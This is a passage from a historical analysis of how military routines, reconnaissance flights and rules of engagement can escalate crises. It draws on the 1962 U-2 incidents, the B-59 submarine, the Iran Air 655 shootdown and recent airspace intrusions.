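Alerts often surprised American leaders. Gates did not expect DEFCON 3 in 1960, Kissinger did not expect the 1973 alert to be in the morning news, and ExComm seems not to have known about the 1962 missile test launch from California. It is much harder to find a Soviet decision that would have been different without these surprises. Khrushchev had made his demands before the 1960 alert, Brezhnev chose not to respond in 1973, and nobody in Moscow appears to have seen the 1962 launch. Able Archer is the best candidate, but the records found so far mostly suggest that it did not change Soviet decisions either.

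This is only limited reassurance, because there are so few cases. If each worldwide alert had carried a 63 percent chance of disaster, the United States would still have had about a 5 percent chance of getting through three safely (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Nobody thinks the risk was that high, but three peaceful outcomes alone are not enough to tell whether it was one in a thousand or one in ten. That difference would matter a great deal to a president deciding whether to order a fourth alert.

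## Reconnaissance flights and air-defence routines

Soviet leaders noticed American aircraft, though they may have hardly noticed some American alerts. In the message of 28 October 1962 that ended the worst of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev complained to Kennedy about a U-2 that had flown over Soviet territory on 27 October, the same day a Soviet missile killed the pilot of another U-2 over Cuba. Both pilots were on scheduled missions, and both met air-defence crews who had very little time to work out why they were there.

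### How the two routines meet

Staff officers plan a reconnaissance flight's route, fuel and rescue aircraft days or weeks ahead, and a senior official often approves several flights at once. The crew may photograph military sites, record radar signals or collect dust from nuclear tests. Most such flights stay outside the other country's airspace, which now extends 12 nautical miles from its coast. Once scheduled, a flight takes off unless someone thinks to cancel it.

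An aircraft flying at 480 knots crosses a 12-nautical-mile belt of territorial airspace in 90 seconds. If air-defence crews waited for a violation, they would have almost no time to respond, so they start their procedure while the aircraft is still outside the belt. The procedure usually has five steps, and each side can misread the other at any of them.

1. **Detection.** Radar operators see a height, a speed and a heading, but not a purpose. If they switch on more radars to see better, the other side may think they are getting ready to fire.
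2. **Identification.** The defenders call the aircraft by radio and compare its track with flights they know about. Reconnaissance pilots often keep radio silence, which looks hostile.
3. **Warning.** Controllers tell the pilot to leave or land. A lost pilot may distrust a voice he doesn't recognise, and a pilot on another frequency hears nothing.
4. **Interception.** Fighters go up to look at the aircraft or turn it away. Its crew cannot tell whether the fighter pilots mean to look, frighten or shoot. If the other side sends an escort to help, the defenders may take it for a second wave.
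5. **Firing.** Someone has to decide whether the aircraft is dangerous before it escapes. If a local officer makes that decision, the other government may assume that his leaders did.

### Maultsby's flight over Chukotka

Captain Charles Maultsby left Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time on 27 October 1962 to fly to the North Pole and back, collecting radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. According to Dobbs (2008), a reporter who drew on the pilot's unpublished journals, the northern lights made it hard for Maultsby to sight the stars, and a compass is little help so close to the Pole. He turned back at a point he hoped was the Pole and ended up more than a thousand miles off course.

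Dobbs and the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute in Washington that published some of his documents, give these times, all in Washington time:

- 11:56 a.m.: Soviet MiG fighters take off from Pevek, on the north coast of the Chukotka peninsula in the far north-east.
- 11:59: Maultsby crosses the Soviet border, at about the time he should have been landing in Alaska.
- 12:29 p.m.: MiGs from Anadyr, on the other side of the peninsula, try to intercept him.
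- About 12:30: General Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, hears the news on a golf course.
- 1:28: With 12 minutes of fuel left, Maultsby shuts down his engine and glides.
- 1:41: McNamara learns that a U-2 is missing. He telephones Kennedy four minutes later.
- 2:25: Maultsby lands on an ice strip at Kotzebue, Alaska.

The Soviet fighters had orders to shoot the pilot down, but they could climb only to about 60,000 feet and he was at 70,000. The first group followed him for 300 miles before it had to turn away for fuel.

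Officers at Power's headquarters could follow the chase because the United States was intercepting the radio traffic of the Soviet air defences. They did not tell Maultsby where he was, for fear of revealing the interception. Navigators in Alaska, working separately, used the stars he reported to work out his position, and told him to turn left until Orion was off his right wingtip. Meanwhile an unknown voice on the same radio, presumably Soviet, was telling him to turn right, deeper into the Soviet Union.

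The Strategic Air Command also asked for two F-102 fighters to protect Maultsby. When American forces went on heightened alert earlier that week, technicians had followed the alert procedure and replaced these aircraft's conventional weapons with nuclear Falcon missiles. The procedure thus put nuclear weapons on an escort mission for a lost plane. Only the president could authorize their use, but a pilot alone in his cockpit could physically fire one. Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, one of the two pilots, wondered what he would do if he met a MiG, since he had no other weapons. The fighters reached Maultsby without meeting the Soviets. The Air Force had still not published its investigation when Dobbs wrote, so his account relies heavily on journals, interviews and a few stray documents.

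There is no sign that Kennedy or McNamara had been told about this flight. Even Maultsby's commander, Colonel John Des Portes, did not know he had gone to the Pole. McNamara heard of the intrusion 1 hour and 42 minutes after it began and more than an hour after Power did. By then two groups of Soviet fighters and a pair of American ones had taken off, and Maultsby had already glided out of Soviet airspace. The Soviet air force had made its first move three minutes before he crossed the border.

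Senior officials knew that a U-2 could stray into Soviet airspace. Morgan recounts that another had done so for more than an hour on 30 August. That incident was part of the background to the restrictions that Bundy and Rusk placed on flights over Cuba in September, but nobody applied its lesson to the air-sampling flights near the Pole.

When Kennedy heard the news, he laughed bitterly and said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word." On Dobbs's account, though, no order to stop the air-sampling flights had been given, because nobody at the Strategic Air Command had considered suspending them. A second U-2 had already set off along Maultsby's route, and McNamara had to order it back. He then stopped all U-2 flights until the Air Force could explain what had gone wrong.

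Maultsby's flight meets all four conditions for routine-driven escalation. It was scheduled, leaders had not foreseen it, the Soviets detected it, and their fighters responded according to their own procedures. Maultsby reached Chukotka because of a navigation error, but the routine mattered because it kept giving pilots the chance to make such errors during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Khrushchev wrote that the Soviets could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". He was accepting Kennedy's terms in that message, and had reason to remind Kennedy of American recklessness. These accounts don't show that any Soviet commander did take it for a bomber. Even if the Soviets recognised it as a reconnaissance plane, it could have alarmed them, because an air force planning a strike would first want fresh photographs.

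### Who ordered the missile fired at Anderson

Major Rudolf Anderson died about 40 minutes before Maultsby crossed the Soviet border. Garthoff (1992) reports in *Soviet Actions and Reactions in the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the Soviet air defences in Cuba had orders to fight only if the United States attacked the island. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the historian Serhii Plokhy used Soviet officers' recollections to trace what happened to those orders overnight.

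On the evening of 26 October the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, expected an air strike within hours. He told Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American planes struck his sites. Castro came to Soviet headquarters that evening and persuaded the generals to switch on their air-defence radars, which an American listening ship detected shortly after midnight. No attack came, and at about eight in the morning, with rain making a strike less likely, Pliyev told his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly. He had also forbidden them to shoot at American aircraft without his personal order.

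Anderson's plane appeared on Soviet radar at 9:12, Havana time, and he did not answer radio calls asking him to identify himself. Over the next hour he photographed much of eastern Cuba. Regimental commanders pressed Major Nikolai Serovoi, the duty officer at the air-defence division in Camagüey, to let them shoot. Serovoi rang headquarters. Pliyev, who had kidney disease and had not slept, had gone to rest, and General Stepan Grechko, his deputy for air defence, could not reach him. Another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, arrived at about ten. When a radar officer reported that the plane would be back over Guantánamo in five minutes, Grechko decided to shoot it down, and Garbuz agreed. Two missiles from a battery near the town of Banes brought the plane down.

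Grechko gave the order with Garbuz's consent, and both men knew that they were breaking Pliyev's rule. Garbuz gave more than one version of Grechko's words, but the versions agree on who decided. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (Ivanov and Malinovsky, 1962), sent the next day, gives their purpose as keeping the photographs out of American hands. The generals had particular cause to worry. During the night a Soviet unit had moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American base at Guantánamo, and Anderson had just flown over their position (National Security Archive, 2008).

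The shootdown is a poor example of a routine escalating a crisis. The crews tracked, called and aimed by drill, but two generals breached orders by deciding to fire, after at least brief thought. It is closer to the case of the rocket commander who takes his brigade out against the president's instructions. Moscow could have been clearer about its orders, though. Garbuz recalled that Pliyev had asked the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. Malinovsky was much firmer about nuclear weapons. About two hours before the shootdown, he repeated "categorically" that Pliyev could not use them without orders from Moscow, and asked him to confirm receipt (Malinovsky, 1962).

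On the 28th he told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", but nobody was punished. In a second telegram that day he referred to an order not to use anti-aircraft missiles and also forbade Pliyev to send up fighters against reconnaissance planes.

The Americans also had a gap between detecting danger and acting on it. The Strategic Air Command cancelled three other U-2 missions planned for that day but let Anderson's go ahead, although the Soviet radars had been on since midnight. An American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft circling outside Cuba picked up the radar that guides the missiles to their target. Its crew reported this to Washington but had no means of warning Anderson. Like Maultsby, he was unaware of a danger that people listening elsewhere had detected.

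In Washington, ExComm assumed Moscow had ordered the shootdown. Kennedy called it "much more of an escalation by them" and could not reconcile it with Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of the night before. McNamara did not know how to interpret it either. They were looking for a single intention behind the letter and the shootdown, but Khrushchev had sent the letter and Grechko had made the decision to fire.

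### Why Kennedy did not strike back

Four days earlier Kennedy had approved a plan for the loss of a U-2. If hostile action was clearly to blame, his advisers expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the anti-aircraft site most likely to have fired, according to minutes at the JFK Library. The State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* records that the Air Force kept eight attack aircraft ready to destroy such a site within two hours. But Kennedy had kept the decision for himself, so pilots could not take off in response to a shootdown without his approval.

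When definite news reached the Joint Chiefs of Staff at six in the evening, Taylor asked whether they should take out a site. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff and usually the most aggressive of them, said no: "We have little to gain and a lot to lose." General Earle Wheeler of the Army agreed, fearing that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles at the United States (State Department, *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*). Taylor objected that the case for a reprisal had not changed in four days.

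Walter Poole, the Joint Staff historian whose paper appears alongside Garthoff's, writes that the chiefs were reluctant to strike a single site because the sites stood in clusters, and the attackers would be exposed to fire from its neighbours. The chiefs also disliked attacking piecemeal. That afternoon they had recommended a large air attack by Monday the 29th, followed by an invasion, so they were rejecting the small strike partly because they wanted a bigger one. Poole found nothing in the transcripts to support the long-circulated story that LeMay had the reprisal ready and the White House stopped it at the last minute. He took his notes before the military burned the original transcripts in the 1970s, so nobody can check the notes against them.

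Kennedy had his own reasons to wait, since a deal seemed within reach and a strike would have killed Soviet soldiers. At nine that evening he told ExComm that the United States should attack the anti-aircraft sites if its planes were fired on the next day and if the outcome of talks between the Soviets and U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, was known. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records both conditions. He had postponed the decision on an expected response until the next day. By then Khrushchev had accepted the deal.

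Robert Kennedy meanwhile used the reprisal as a threat. He told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the military was demanding that the president "respond to fire with fire", and that the government would have to do so. Dobrynin (1962) reported this to Moscow that night in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*. The chiefs did want to attack Cuba, but they had just advised against the limited reply that this phrase suggests, so a prepared response can be a useful threat even when the people who would carry it out don't want to.

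Plokhy thinks the shootdown was a key factor in Khrushchev's decision to settle. An aide remembered that Khrushchev was seriously alarmed that a middle-ranking officer could have ordered a missile fired. But Khrushchev had offered terms twice before he heard about it, so the news probably hurried him towards a bargain he already wanted. Here a local officer's shot frightened both leaders into caution, but only because Kennedy had an evening to think.

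The White House kept revising the plan after the missiles began to leave Cuba. Its *Memorandum for the NSC Executive Committee* (8 November 1962) considers sending Khrushchev a message if another plane was shot at, and delaying the attack until he replied.

### Four later incidents

Later cases can be compared on the same points: what the flight was, who acted against it, and whether leaders then allowed a response to go ahead.

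| Incident | The flight | Who acted | What leaders did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC-121, 15 April 1969 | US Navy plane recording signals about 90 nautical miles off North Korea | Two North Korean fighters shot it down, killing all 31 aboard | President Richard Nixon considered bombing an airfield, then resumed the flights with fighter escorts |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1 September 1983 | South Korean airliner, far off course over Soviet territory | A Soviet fighter shot it down on the orders of regional commanders, killing all 269 aboard | President Ronald Reagan condemned it and imposed limited sanctions |
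| EP-3, 1 April 2001 | US Navy plane recording signals about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan | A Chinese fighter flew close and the two collided, killing the Chinese pilot | China held the 24 crew for 11 days; the US expressed regret and soon resumed flights |
| MQ-9, 14 March 2023 | American drone over the Black Sea | Two Russian fighters dumped fuel on it and, by the American account, one struck its propeller | The two defence ministers spoke by telephone; flights continued |

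Nixon, like Kennedy, knew that such flights took place but had not approved the one that went wrong. He told reporters that American planes had already flown about 190 similar missions that year. The American schedule explains why the EC-121 was there but little about the attack. North Korean fighters had to fly 90 miles out to sea to reach a slow propeller aircraft that was no threat to the coast, and they did so on Kim Il Sung's birthday. That looks like an ambush ordered at a high level, although no North Korean record has confirmed it.

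Soviet air defence misidentified the airliner. An American RC-135, a large four-engined reconnaissance jet, had been flying off Kamchatka earlier that night, waiting for a Soviet missile test. The International Civil Aviation Organization concluded in 1993 that the Soviet air-defence command had assumed the intruder was an RC-135 and had not done everything it could to identify it. Gennadi Osipovich, the pilot who fired, later said that he had seen the aircraft's lights and that nobody on the ground had asked him what type it was. American reconnaissance flights were so regular that the Soviets had come to expect them, so they mistook an unfamiliar aircraft for a familiar one and killed people who had no part in the routine.

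In December 2000, months before the collision off Hainan, American officials complained to China that Chinese fighters were flying dangerously close to American aircraft. Both sides therefore knew that the interceptions had changed, but they kept to their schedules. Each government blamed the other's pilot for the collision. It is quite possible that Chinese leaders wanted the harassment but that nobody wanted the crash.

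It is similarly unclear whether two incidents over the Black Sea were deliberate. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British RC-135. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation that the cause was a technical malfunction. A year later the BBC, citing Western defence sources, reported that the pilot had misunderstood his ground controller and believed he had permission to fire. After the MQ-9 came down in March 2023, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the interception was clearly intentional but that he was not sure whether the contact was. Russia denied any contact and later decorated the pilots.

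### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Dutch F-35s and Polish F-16s took off, and NATO aircraft shot down some of the drones, the first time the alliance had done so over its own territory during the war. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course and that it had warned Poland. Prime Minister Donald Tusk rejected the idea that the drones had entered by mistake.

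Jamming can make drones stray, so one or two crossing the border would be weak evidence of a plan. It less easily explains the twenty that entered Poland in one night, although the same interference could have affected a whole group. Poland and its allies consulted under the NATO treaty and reinforced their air defences, but they did not attack anything in Russia or Belarus.

Ten days later three Russian MiG-31s flew through Estonian airspace over the Gulf of Finland for about 12 minutes. The Estonian government said that their transponders, which identify aircraft to air traffic control, were off and that the pilots were not in radio contact. Russia replied that they were on a scheduled flight to Kaliningrad over neutral waters. Italian F-35s intercepted them and escorted them out. NATO explained afterwards that its forces had seen no immediate threat. Turkish pilots had fired after a 17-second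 intrusion in 2015, so the length of a violation is a poor predictor of how it will end. What the defenders are permitted to do and how dangerous they think the aircraft is matter far more.

In December 2025, Japan accused Chinese carrier fighters of aiming their radars at Japanese F-15s off Okinawa. China replied that switching on a search radar in training was normal. Pilots use radar both to search and to guide missiles, so the Japanese crews had to judge in flight how the Chinese pilots were using it.

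On 3 February 2026 an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone approaching the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* in the Arabian Sea. The American military said the purpose of the drone's approach was unclear, while Iranian media described an ordinary surveillance mission over international waters. The two governments still held talks in Oman that week.

### Telling routine from pressure

These denials are a problem for the argument that routines cause escalation, because governments often send aircraft close to a border, or fighters close to an aircraft, to frighten the other side or test its response. In such cases, they can use the word "routine" to disguise an action that leaders ordered.

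In 1962, US Navy jets flew low-level reconnaissance missions over Cuba day after day. The Soviet general Leonid Garbuz thought he was living through a "psychic attack". According to Plokhy, psychological warfare was not part of the American strategy, but commanders did hope that Soviet crews would grow so used to the planes that they would be slow to recognise a real strike.

A researcher can start by comparing flights during the crisis with the record from before it. The polar air-sampling flights continued through October just as before, which fits a routine that everybody had forgotten. If flights come closer than before, in larger numbers or on politically chosen dates, somebody has probably made a decision. This test can miss cases where a government leaves a provocative schedule alone because the provocation suits it.

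The crew's behaviour also helps show whether an intrusion was accidental. Maultsby broadcast distress calls in plain English and headed for home as soon as he knew where he was. Pilots who ignore calls and fly on in formation have a weaker claim to be lost. Anderson's silence, however, was standard practice on a reconnaissance mission and proves nothing about Kennedy's intentions that morning.

In the first few days, leaders' reactions are often the best evidence of whether they ordered an incident. McNamara recalled the second U-2 within hours, and Malinovsky forbade further shots. A government that decorates the pilots has at least approved of the result, but it may not have ordered the flight. Establishing that requires the tasking documents, which show who scheduled the flight, who reviewed it and what the pilot was told to do if challenged. Historians have some of these documents for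 1962, but for the MiG-31s over the Gulf of Finland they have only the radar tracks and the two governments' accounts.

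## Rules of engagement and local commanders

The Soviet generals who shot down Anderson's U-2 broke an order that reserved the decision for their commander. More often, a local commander's orders allow him to fire if he judges that certain conditions hold. The outcome then depends partly on rules written in advance and partly on how he reads the situation.

### How the rules work

Rules of engagement usually start from self-defence. A commander may use force to protect his unit, and American rules make this a duty. The rules distinguish between a hostile act, an attack already under way, and hostile intent, the threat of an imminent attack. A commander has to infer intent from signs such as an aircraft's course, its speed and its silence on the radio. On 18 April 1988 the captain of the cruiser USS *Wainwright* acted on hostile intent when he fired at an Iranian F-4 fighter in the Persian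 Gulf after it ignored repeated warnings and kept closing on the ship.

Leaders can keep or delegate decisions to use force beyond self-defence. During the 1962 quarantine Kennedy made every boarding decision himself, according to Pocalyko (1987), a US Navy officer. At the other extreme, under what the Navy calls command by negation, a subordinate goes ahead unless his superior objects. Pocalyko also contrasts explicit rules, under which a commander may do only what is on the list, with exclusionary rules, under which he may do anything the list does not forbid. The Navy asked for exclusionary rules in 1962 but did not get them. In an unforeseen situation, explicit rules can leave a commander unable to respond, while exclusionary rules can let him act in ways the president did not expect.

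Rules often loosen as the alert level rises, as they did for the bomber wing commanders who could then move armed aircraft without asking permission. A government may also declare an enemy force hostile, after which a captain needs only to identify a target as part of that force before firing. Tension can have a similar effect even when the rules stay the same, much as it reduced the evidence that missile-warning officers needed. A radar track looks more threatening if intelligence reports have warned of an attack that weekend.

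### Firing too early and firing too late

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 of its crew. The ship had not fired at the jet. The American military then revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. In his comments on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the revision clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent, and stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

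A simple calculation shows what a captain has to weigh. Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft is attacking, D the number of people who would die on the ship if he let an attacker come on, and K the number who would die if he shot down an innocent aircraft. If his missiles always work, firing costs fewer lives on average when

p · D > (1 − p) · K, or p > K ÷ (K + D)

Suppose D is 40, close to the *Stark*'s losses. If the aircraft is certainly a fighter with a crew of two, the captain should fire when he thinks the chance of an attack is above 2 ÷ 42, or about 5 percent. If an innocent aircraft would be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is 290 ÷ 330, or about 88 percent. Mistaking an airliner for a fighter therefore makes an attack seem more likely and makes firing by mistake seem less deadly. The calculation leaves out the danger of starting a war, which is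 a reason to hesitate before firing on a fighter too.

Waiting would give the captain more information, but an aircraft at 380 knots covers more than six nautical miles a minute. Iranian fighters carried Maverick missiles, which they could launch from up to 13 miles away. A ship that detected a fighter approaching at that speed from 47 miles away had just over five minutes before the fighter could launch.

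### Leaders, theatre commanders and ships

Bouchard, a US Navy officer, developed his theory of stratified interaction to address the problem of controlling such encounters from a distance. In a crisis, leaders bargain with opposing leaders, theatre commanders respond to opposing theatre commanders, and ships manoeuvre against the ships and aircraft they meet. These interactions can run separately when the crisis is acute, leaders have delegated control, and the opposing forces are close enough to detect and answer each other's moves quickly.

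Most control from above is then indirect. Leaders and admirals exercise it beforehand, through rules of engagement, standing orders, plans and training. Bouchard calls an interaction decoupled when commanders on the scene make decisions that leaders would not have made to support their own diplomacy. He identifies seven possible causes:

- communications and information problems
- impaired decision-making among the leaders
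- a very fast-moving local situation
- ambiguous orders
- orders that make no tactical sense
- unsuitable guidance in standing orders and similar instructions
- deliberate unauthorized action by commanders

Bouchard calls an interaction decoupled only if there is evidence of one of these causes and of on-scene decisions that conflicted with the leaders' strategy. Unsuitable standing guidance is the cause closest to Allison's argument. Grechko's order to fire at Anderson would count as unauthorized action, so a loss of control by leaders does not by itself show that a routine was to blame.

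Leaders and captains may also disagree about how dangerous a situation is. A president who wants to keep negotiating may think war unlikely, while a captain within range of enemy missiles may believe that whoever fires first will win.

Bouchard studied naval operations in four crises between 1958 and 1973, including the Cuban missile crisis. None escalated to war, so he could look for what kept local clashes from spreading but could not observe one that spread.

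### Signalling submarines in October 1962

On 23 October 1962 Admiral Anderson, the chief of naval operations, warned McNamara that Soviet submarines might endanger the ships enforcing the quarantine. McNamara wanted a way to tell a submerged submarine to surface and identify itself. According to a National Security Archive chronology, Vice Admiral Griffin told him that practice depth charges, training devices with an explosive charge about the size of a hand grenade, would work best.

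The next day Washington sent the procedure to its embassy in Moscow to pass on to the Soviet government. Under the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962), American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps with the code letters IDKCA, which meant "rise to surface". No evidence has emerged that the Soviet government told its submarines. A crew that had not been told had no way to know that a small explosion beside the hull was a request to surface.

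Kennedy learned of the procedure at ExComm on 24 October, before any ship had used it on a Soviet submarine. He asked McNamara whether they could avoid having the first exchange with a Russian submarine, saying "almost anything but that". McNamara said there was no alternative because the danger to American ships was too great. Robert Kennedy's notes, which the National Security Archive quotes, describe these minutes as "the time of greatest worry to the President".

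Neither man knew how the submarines were armed. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Murmansk area on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel, each with one nuclear torpedo among its weapons. The National Security Archive reports that their captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull, above or below the waterline. The boats were not designed for tropical waters, so conditions on board were atrocious. Valentin Savitsky was the captain of B-59, one of the four submarines. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was also aboard and held the same rank.

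American destroyers caught up with B-59 on 27 October, the day of the two U-2 incidents. According to the deck log of one destroyer, USS *Beale*, its crew signalled with practice depth charges until the submarine surfaced.

### How close B-59 came to firing

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board. The Russian writer Alexander Mozgovoy published it in 2002. Orlov described men fainting in the heat as charges exploded around the hull. Savitsky could not reach Moscow, concluded that war might already have started, and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov's account includes no order to launch the torpedo and is less dramatic than popular retellings, in which the three officers held a vote and Arkhipov alone refused to fire.

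Arkhipov gave a different account in his *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), in which the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. According to the National Security Archive, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinding searchlights, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire, and destroyers cutting close in front of the boat. He described no order involving the nuclear torpedo. Gary Slaughter, a junior officer on the destroyer USS *Cony*, later supported part of his account. Slaughter recalled that an American plane dropped flares, that Savitsky turned the submarine as if to aim its torpedoes, and that the *Cony* signalled an apology.

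Neither Russian account is fully reliable. Orlov's became public forty years later, in a book that relied on interviews because the official records were closed, and no published log confirms Savitsky's order. Arkhipov had a reason to leave the torpedo out of his account. The National Security Archive thinks he was presenting the official public version, and he began by attacking a 1995 newspaper article about the submarines and their nuclear weapons, which he thought was meant to denigrate them. There is fairly good evidence that Savitsky believed at some point that the Americans were attacking him, but much weaker evidence of how close he came to launching the torpedo.

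The accounts also differ on when the danger arose, which affects the argument about routines. In Orlov's version, the signalling procedure almost provoked the shot. But Griffin proposed that procedure and McNamara approved it for this crisis, and Kennedy foresaw that it could go wrong. This version therefore fails the second condition for routine-driven escalation and is closer to a leader's misjudgment made without a crucial fact. In Arkhipov's version, the procedure had already achieved its purpose when the planes made their low passes. The procedure did not require the passes, and there is no sign that Kennedy or McNamara knew about them. If the crews were doing what they usually did to Soviet submarines, the passes are the better example of a routine.

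The Soviet instructions may have helped. On either account the hull was intact, so the condition for using the nuclear torpedo had not been met. An officer arguing for restraint could have pointed this out.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the cruiser USS *Vincennes*. Captain Will Rogers took his ship towards them, asked for permission to engage, and opened fire at 10:13, Iranian time. ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats, places the ship in Iranian territorial waters at the time. In radio warnings to aircraft that morning, the crew claimed that the ship was in international waters.

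Four minutes later an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force shared with airlines. The Department of Defense's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed what followed:

- **10:17:** Flight 655 to Dubai leaves 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar detects it 47 miles away. Following a standing instruction, an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crosses the coast.
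- **10:19 to 10:20:** The crew begins radio warnings. The identification supervisor sees a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announces a possible F-14.
- **10:21:** The ship tells Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander in Bahrain, that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. Less agrees but tells the crew to warn it first. An officer stands up and says that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises his hand to acknowledge him.
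- **10:22:** The aircraft reaches 20 miles. Rogers holds his fire because his crew has detected no radar signals from it.
- **10:23:** An operator starts calling out that the aircraft is descending.
- **10:24:** Rogers turns the firing key at about 10 miles. Two missiles destroy the aircraft, killing all 290 people on board.

The cruiser's Aegis combat system recorded what its sensors detected. Aegis could also engage targets automatically, but people made the decisions that day, and much of what they reported was wrong.

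| | What crew members reported | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identity code | A military code linked to F-14s | The civilian code 6760 throughout the flight |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and falling | 12,950 feet at launch and rising |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Route | Veering off into an attack | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had pointed his receiver at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the receiver did not follow the plane automatically. It stayed pointed at the airport, where a military aircraft may have been on the ground, for almost 90 seconds.

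Investigators found the altitude error harder to explain. The man reporting a descent had a display that showed the altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested that once he was sure the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously made the data fit an attack. Fogarty thought the man might also have confused altitude with range, which was falling. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

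Rogers was directing a gun battle, and his large screens could not show altitude. He relied on his air-warfare adviser, who could have checked on his own console whether the aircraft was descending but did not. Rogers had moved this officer, his best in air warfare, into a new post beside him for operations in the Gulf. The adviser also had to talk to headquarters by radio, and an inexperienced officer had taken over his old job. Allison's point that organizations supply the information on which leaders decide applies to Rogers as well as to presidents.

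Officials in Washington repeated the ship's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. Iran's government called the shootdown deliberate. Two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, and some historians think fear of a wider war with the United States contributed to this. If so, the Iranians misread the shootdown as a decision by American leaders, but the misreading made them more cautious.

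### What the rules decided

The rules and standing instructions provided the label "assumed enemy", called for the warnings, and made Rogers responsible for protecting his ship, but they did not require him to fire. He had announced a limit of 20 miles and then let the aircraft come to 10 miles, against his adviser's recommendation. The shootdown therefore only partly meets the first condition for routine-driven escalation, which is that an organization fixed the action in advance.

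The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was watching the same aircraft. He judged it no threat because of its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and past experience. But he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for him, so the comparison does not prove that Rogers was reckless.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about what led Rogers to fire. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the report of a descent may have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser. Crowe thought the report was probably not decisive and recommended dropping the letter, and Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci then directed Crist to withdraw it. Crowe argued that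 without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

Crowe's argument is weak because a captain who knows that a contact may be an airliner has much more reason to wait than one who believes it is a fighter. Even a real F-14 would probably not have been attacking. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft, yet the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping was in February. Rogers could reply that most of those challenges took place on quieter days, and that Iranian fighters had taken off during the sea battle of 18 April.

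### Would tighter rules have helped?

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. A rule against firing first would have saved Flight 655, but it would have required captains to accept the risk of another *Stark*. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft might have changed nothing, because the crew believed this one was descending.

Asking a superior did not help either, because Less had no live data link to the *Vincennes* and had to rely on what its crew told him. Requiring his permission would have added an approval step without an independent check of the aircraft.

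Fogarty also wanted to tell Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected the message because international aviation officials were already handling the matter. Flight 655's assigned altitude was 14,000 feet, so American forces would still not have presumed it harmless.

A rule requiring officers to check important reports would have been more useful. Crowe recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm them, especially those that arrive just before the captain decides to fire. That officer needed only to look at his console. Better warnings might also have helped. The crew sent some warnings on a military frequency that airliners do not normally monitor, and Fogarty found that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

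The submarine procedure had a similar weakness. McNamara could have told his captains not to drop charges until Moscow confirmed that its submarines knew the signal. That would have slowed the hunt while American ships were within torpedo range, and Moscow might never have answered. A ban on low passes and gunfire around a submarine that had already surfaced would have had almost no drawbacks for the Navy.

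## Alexander George's requirements of crisis management and what military operations need

During the hunt for Soviet submarines in 1962, the diplomats' need for time conflicted with the safety of American ships. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that careful crisis management often sharpens such conflicts between political and military needs. He listed what a president needs from his forces in the opening chapter of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971), a study of American policy in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam.

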